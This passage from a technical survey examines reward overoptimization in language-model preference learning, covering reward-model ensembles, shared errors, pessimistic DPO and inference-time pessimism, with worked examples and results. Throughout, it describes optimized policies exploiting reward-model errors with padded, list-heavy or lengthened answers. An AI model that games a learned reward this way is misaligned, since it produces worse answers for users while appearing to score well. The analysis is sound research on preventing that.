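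In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, the penalty on action a₂ does not shrink with more data, so halving the radius can leave an overestimate of half that penalty at every sample size. The closest offline counterpart is Wu, Yang and colleagues' result for greedy learning, which uses a KL penalty instead of a confidence set and also requires a correct reward class.

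## Whether pessimism still prevents overoptimization

An optimizer can exploit errors that a learned reward has because the learner saw too few comparisons, and pessimism was designed to address this problem. It can also exploit an error that every plausible reward shares, as in the padded-answer example. In that case, even the lowest value those rewards assign is too high. As before, calculations without a named source are short derivations.

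### Too little data or a shared error

Both problems occur in the toy example. Suppose the learner splits its comparisons into three equal parts, fits one reward to each part, and values each policy at the lowest value the three rewards give it. The three rewards form a small ensemble, which is what people usually use in practice instead of a confidence set. The learner moves away from the reference policy, which is optimal, only if all three parts favour the spiked reward.

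| Comparisons | Expected loss, ensemble of three | Expected loss, greedy learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| 30,000 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| 300,000 | 0.092 | 0.100 |

With little data, the three rewards often disagree by chance, which keeps the learner at the reference, but they agree on the wrong reward as the data grows.

Two measurements would distinguish the problems in a trained model. Both need a judgement of quality from outside the reward model, such as human ratings or a program's check of the answer.

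| Measurement | Too little data | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more comparisons of the same kind and optimize again | True reward improves | True reward levels off or falls |
| Score the optimized policy's responses with separately trained reward models | The models disagree | The models agree with each other but not with the outside judgement |

An error shared by all the trained reward models does not prove that the reward class is wrong. The data may lack comparisons of the exploited responses, and every trained model may extrapolate in the same way even though the class contains rewards that extrapolate differently. New comparisons of those responses would show whether the error comes from the class or from the missing data.

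In the padded-answer example, suppose annotators also compare the padded answer with the short one, as often as they compare the informative answer with the short one. The fitted reward per extra page drops from 1 to about −0.01, so the model predicts that the informative and padded answers each beat the short one about 50% of the time. The informative answer actually wins 73% of the time and the padded one 38%. The model now fits the old comparisons worse, which suggests that the class cannot fit both kinds of comparison. If the class had a separate feature for padding, the same new comparisons would correct the error.

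### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. The five shared a pretrained network and a dataset and differed only in their random seeds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The learned reward models in the main results had 44 million parameters. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

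They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One of their optimizers was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score. With N up to 12,500, optimizing the lowest score or the variance-penalized mean did not lead to overoptimization, but optimizing the plain mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels.

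Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

No reward in the class was correct in this experiment. The model standing in for the true reward was about 160 times larger than the learned models, and the labels did not follow Bradley-Terry. With noisy labels, the better response wins 75% of the time regardless of the margin. No reward can reproduce this for three or more responses, because under Bradley-Terry the margin between the best and worst of three responses must equal the sum of the two margins between neighbors. So pessimism can work under misspecification. But the larger gain with noisy labels suggests that the ensemble mainly corrected sampling error,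 and the experiment cannot separate that effect from correcting misspecification.

Taking the lowest score for each response is more cautious than the LCB, which applies a single reward to all of a policy's responses. But each reward has a free constant, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum is meaningless if this constant differs between models. They therefore add a training term that pulls the rewards of the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

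Their ensembles were more varied, and two of their three datasets had human preference labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. That gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining usually chose different responses as the best of 16.

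In best-of-N sampling on the summarization task, with a larger reward model as the judge, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy this often:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged. Evaluation with a language model that had no access to those data showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

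They then looked for errors that survived in the ensemble and found five. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The individual reward models led to similar changes, so combining them did not help.

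The problem with lists looks like a case of missing data. The comparisons contained little evidence for or against lists, and the 770-million-parameter network used in this test could probably represent a reward that is indifferent to them. If so, a full version space would contain such a reward. But an ensemble includes only rewards that ordinary training reaches, and training with different seeds did not reach this one. In practice, an ensemble can therefore fail in the same way as a confidence set from a wrong class, even if the network is flexible enough.

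A formal confidence set does not necessarily prevent overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues object that sets like the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues account for uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not for uncertainty in the features learned in pretraining.

### Why disagreement misses the shared part

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble's disagreement can measure. Suppose J evaluators score responses to one prompt. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error eⱼ = c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all evaluators and uⱼ belongs to evaluator j alone. Both parts vary between responses, average to zero and are independent. Then

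- the variance of the error in the mean score is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and
- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

The shared part, c, does not appear in the second formula. With five evaluators, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the disagreement is 0.08 and the error variance is 1.02. Swapping the two variances raises the disagreement to 0.8 and lowers the error variance to 0.3. A penalty on disagreement would therefore be ten times larger after the swap, even though the mean score is more accurate.

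Without further assumptions, no statistic computed from the scores alone, including their minimum, can identify the error that all evaluators share. We can add any function h of the response that averages to zero to the true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error. This changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. The padded-answer example had the same problem, because one dataset was compatible with two different true rewards.

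Error shared by the evaluators does more damage when the search covers more responses. Suppose the mean score's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Then the response with the highest mean score among K has expected quality at most 2√(2v·ln K) below that of the best of the K. Going from 32 to 1,024 responses raises this bound by a factor of 1.4. Adding evaluators lowers v, but never below Var(c), the variance of the shared error c.

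Measuring the shared error requires an outside judgement of quality, and noise in that judgement cannot be distinguished from shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judgements with independent errors avoid this problem, because the noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. Independent judgements are hard to find. Two learned models they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

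In one audit, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The formula for this equivalent number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of evaluators and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, so ρ was about 0.56. At that correlation, any number of evaluators would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent ones. The audit measured errors against another learned model, so some of the apparent correlation may come from that model's own noise.

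A second audit used correct answers as the outside standard. Five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 37% of the questions had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean of the five evaluators' scores was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single evaluator's score (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Choosing by the minimum score was correct on 10.8% of questions and choosing by the mean on 10.0%, a difference well within the noise. Selection was unusually difficult in this audit because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

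### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Because a shared error produces no disagreement, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize unfamiliar responses instead in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network on typical responses from the language model to predict a reward model's internal features. They then subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from a response's reward, since a poor prediction indicates that the response is unusual.

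They tested this on best-of-N sampling with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, a general-purpose reward model called OASST, and N up to 512. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The small network saw only GSM8K questions in training, while the tests also included harder mathematics (MATH-500) and general reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table gives accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512:

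| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced overoptimization. It also worked without the reward, by choosing the most typical answer, and this was the best method on two of the three tasks. If the reward were pure noise, accuracy would be the same at every N. Accuracy instead fell to 1.7%, which means the reward had a systematic error that gave the highest scores disproportionately to wrong answers.

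The test is therefore relevant to wrong rewards, but it doesn't show that the lower bounds were valid. The method doesn't ensure that the reward minus the penalty lies below the true reward. The accompanying theorem covers a simplified setting with a linear true reward. The penalty helps with errors on unusual responses, whatever caused them, but not with errors on familiar ones.

The penalty's success also depends on the small network being somewhat inaccurate. Versions that predicted the features more closely also predicted unusual responses well, so their final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler versions. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model favours a long, wrong answer without the required final line, while the penalty favours a short, correct answer that has it.

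### Pessimistic ensembles without a reward model

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, with a slightly more conservative loss than usual. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns it, after adjusting for differences in scale, so a response is likely only if all the policies favour it.

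In their experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and levelled off once L was 2 or 3, depending on the model. They also compared it with two other methods that resist overoptimization: χ²PO, which penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly than DPO does, and DPO with an added imitation loss. The win rates at each method's best point in training, with standard errors, were:

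| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

These results are good evidence about sampling error but weak evidence about misspecification. The ensemble members differ only in which comparisons they were trained on, as in the three-part ensemble for the toy problem, and they all start from the same pretrained model. The win rates come from AlpacaEval2, which uses a language model as the judge, so they would not reveal an error shared by the judge and the policies.

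The theorem assumes that annotators follow Bradley-Terry and that prompts and responses form a finite table with a separate reward for each entry, so the reward class is correct by construction. It also requires more ensemble members than the experiments used. For one prompt with 100 possible responses and 95% confidence, it requires 43. In practice, adding too many members lowered the win rate in two of the models, because each member then had less data.

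### When online training follows conservative training

Pessimistic guarantees apply to the policy that the learner returns, but developers may later train that policy against another reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative training led to more overoptimization in this second stage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty, then trained each resulting model on GSM8K questions against the mean score of three smaller reward models. They measured overoptimization by adding up the periods in which the learned reward had grown more than true accuracy, relative to their starting values. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 at penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38.

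The experiment does not establish the paradox. Each setting has one run, and three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grows with the first-stage strength, so the runs differ in both stages.

The damage measure has a serious problem because it divides by the starting value and ignores periods in which accuracy has grown more than the learned reward. In the least conservative run, the difference in growth reached about −3 million. The formula gives roughly that value if accuracy starts at zero and rises to 36%, because the divisor is then just a constant of about 10⁻⁷. A huge negative value may therefore reflect an improvement in accuracy, which the measure counts as zero damage.

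The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty makes responses less varied and so moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the variety of responses was nearly the same in all three runs, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the training data. They also state a proposition that variety falls as the penalty grows, but its proof derives the opposite.

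In this experiment, "pessimism" means a KL penalty in DPO, not a confidence set, and the second stage optimizes an ordinary mean. The concern behind the experiment is still reasonable, because a lower bound for one policy implies nothing about the policy that later training produces.

### Limiting departure from the base policy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do not assume a reward class. They take a reward model r̂ as given, whatever the source of its errors, and study how well a learner can choose a response to a given prompt. Let ε_avg be the root mean square error of r̂ on responses from the base policy, which here is also the reference policy π₀. Unlike the approximation error ε, this average can stay small even if r̂ is badly wrong about a rare response.

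How far a policy π departs from the base policy is measured by A(π), the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses y from π. It is 1 for the base policy. For a policy that always gives one response, it is 1 divided by that response's probability under the base policy. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims at the policy that maximizes

J(π, r̂) − (w/2)·(A(π) − 1),

where w is the weight of the penalty and J is the value for this one prompt. The exact solution is

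π̂(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·max(0, r̂(x, y) − t)/w,

with the threshold t set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below t get probability zero. The algorithm samples from this policy without training a new model:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy, score them, and find the t for which max(0, r̂ − t)/w averages 1.
2. Draw responses from the base policy one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − t).
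3. Return the first accepted response, or the last one drawn if none of N is accepted.

A short derivation for the exact solution shows why this prevents overoptimization. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, r̂ misjudges the value of any policy π by at most ε_avg·√A(π). For the chosen policy this is a bound on η, the overestimate that ordinary coverage conditions leave uncontrolled. Because the penalty also grows with A(π̂), it offsets all but ε_avg²/(2w) of that overestimate. Against a comparison policy π†,

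regret ≤ ε_avg·√A(π†) + w·A(π†)/2 + ε_avg²/(2w).

Setting w = ε_avg/√A(π†) gives a bound of 2·ε_avg·√A(π†). Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this order for the sampling algorithm itself, once N is large enough. They also prove that every method loses at least a quarter of ε_avg·√A(π†) on some problem, so the rate is the best possible if nothing else is known about the errors.

Best-of-N sampling has no such protection as N grows. One term in its regret bound falls as 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. Another grows as √N·ε_avg, because more draws are also more likely to include a response whose reward r̂ overestimates. If ε_avg = 0.01, the second term reaches 1 at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues show that regret does grow this way on some problems. Even with the best N, regret can be of order ε_avg^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about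 0.05 here, compared with 0.01 for their method. A well-chosen N does nearly as well as their method if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base policy.

The padded-answer example shows the difference. Suppose the base policy gives the short answer 49% of the time, the informative answer 49% and the padded answer 2%. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −0.5. Then ε_avg is about 0.35, and the recommended w for competing with the informative answer is about 0.25.

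| Method | Chance of the padded answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2% | 0.48 |
| Best of 5 | 10% | 0.83 |
| Best of 20 | 33% | 0.50 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | −0.30 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, large N | 12% | 0.83 |

A pessimistic learner with the earlier confidence set, θ from 0.8 to 1.2, would always give the padded answer. InferenceTimePessimism does not detect that r̂ overrates padded answers, but it avoids this result because they are rare under the base policy. If the base policy gave each answer a third of the time, ε_avg would be 1.44. With the recommended w, the method would then choose the padded answer 70% of the time, and its average true reward would be −0.05, lower than the base policy's 0.17.

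A KL penalty gives weaker protection because it can let the policy raise a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/w. Under the χ² penalty (the A(π) term above), the factor grows only in proportion to 1/w. For the same reason, sampling from the KL-penalized policy can take exponentially many draws.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The tests were GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Their method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of test and reward model, but many differences were within the error bars. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model and their method raised it by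 0.9%. They used the best w for each combination, which favours their method. With the stronger reward models, best-of-N often did just as well even at this N.

### What a confidence set could add

An enlarged confidence set requires a bound on the largest error of the uniformly best reward, which no fixed dataset can provide. InferenceTimePessimism requires only the average error on the base policy's responses, which people can estimate by labelling a random sample.

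With comparison data, two independent annotators per pair are enough to estimate the model's squared prediction error. Let p be the true chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first response, and p̂ the model's prediction. Each annotator's choice is coded as 1 or 0, and p̂ is subtracted from it. The product of the two results averages (p − p̂)², because the annotators' independent noise cancels. Dividing by the squared smallest slope of σ gives an upper bound on the squared margin error. This estimate includes sampling error, shared error and misspecification, so they don't have to be separated first.

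In exchange, the learner must stay near the base policy. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative because it limits all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They add that it rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Coste and colleagues similarly found that preventing overoptimization with only a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the initial model, reduced performance much more than combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty.

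A learner that relies on this bound may give up excellent responses that are rare under the base policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε_avg = 0.05, and an excellent response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the base policy. For the policy that always gives this response, A is 10,000 and the regret bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. A learner using a confidence set from a correct reward class might still choose the response if its features resemble those of responses in the data. With a wrong class, the same extrapolation may lead to the padded answer. A set wide enough to allow for that may be vacuous and also keep the learner at the reference.

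A learner that can collect new labels can move further by taking several steps. A policy that raises the excellent response's probability only tenfold has an A of at most 10, which gives a bound of about 0.32. People could then label responses from the new policy, and the learner could refit the reward and repeat the process, as long as ε_avg stays small under each new base policy. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot check that condition after the first step.
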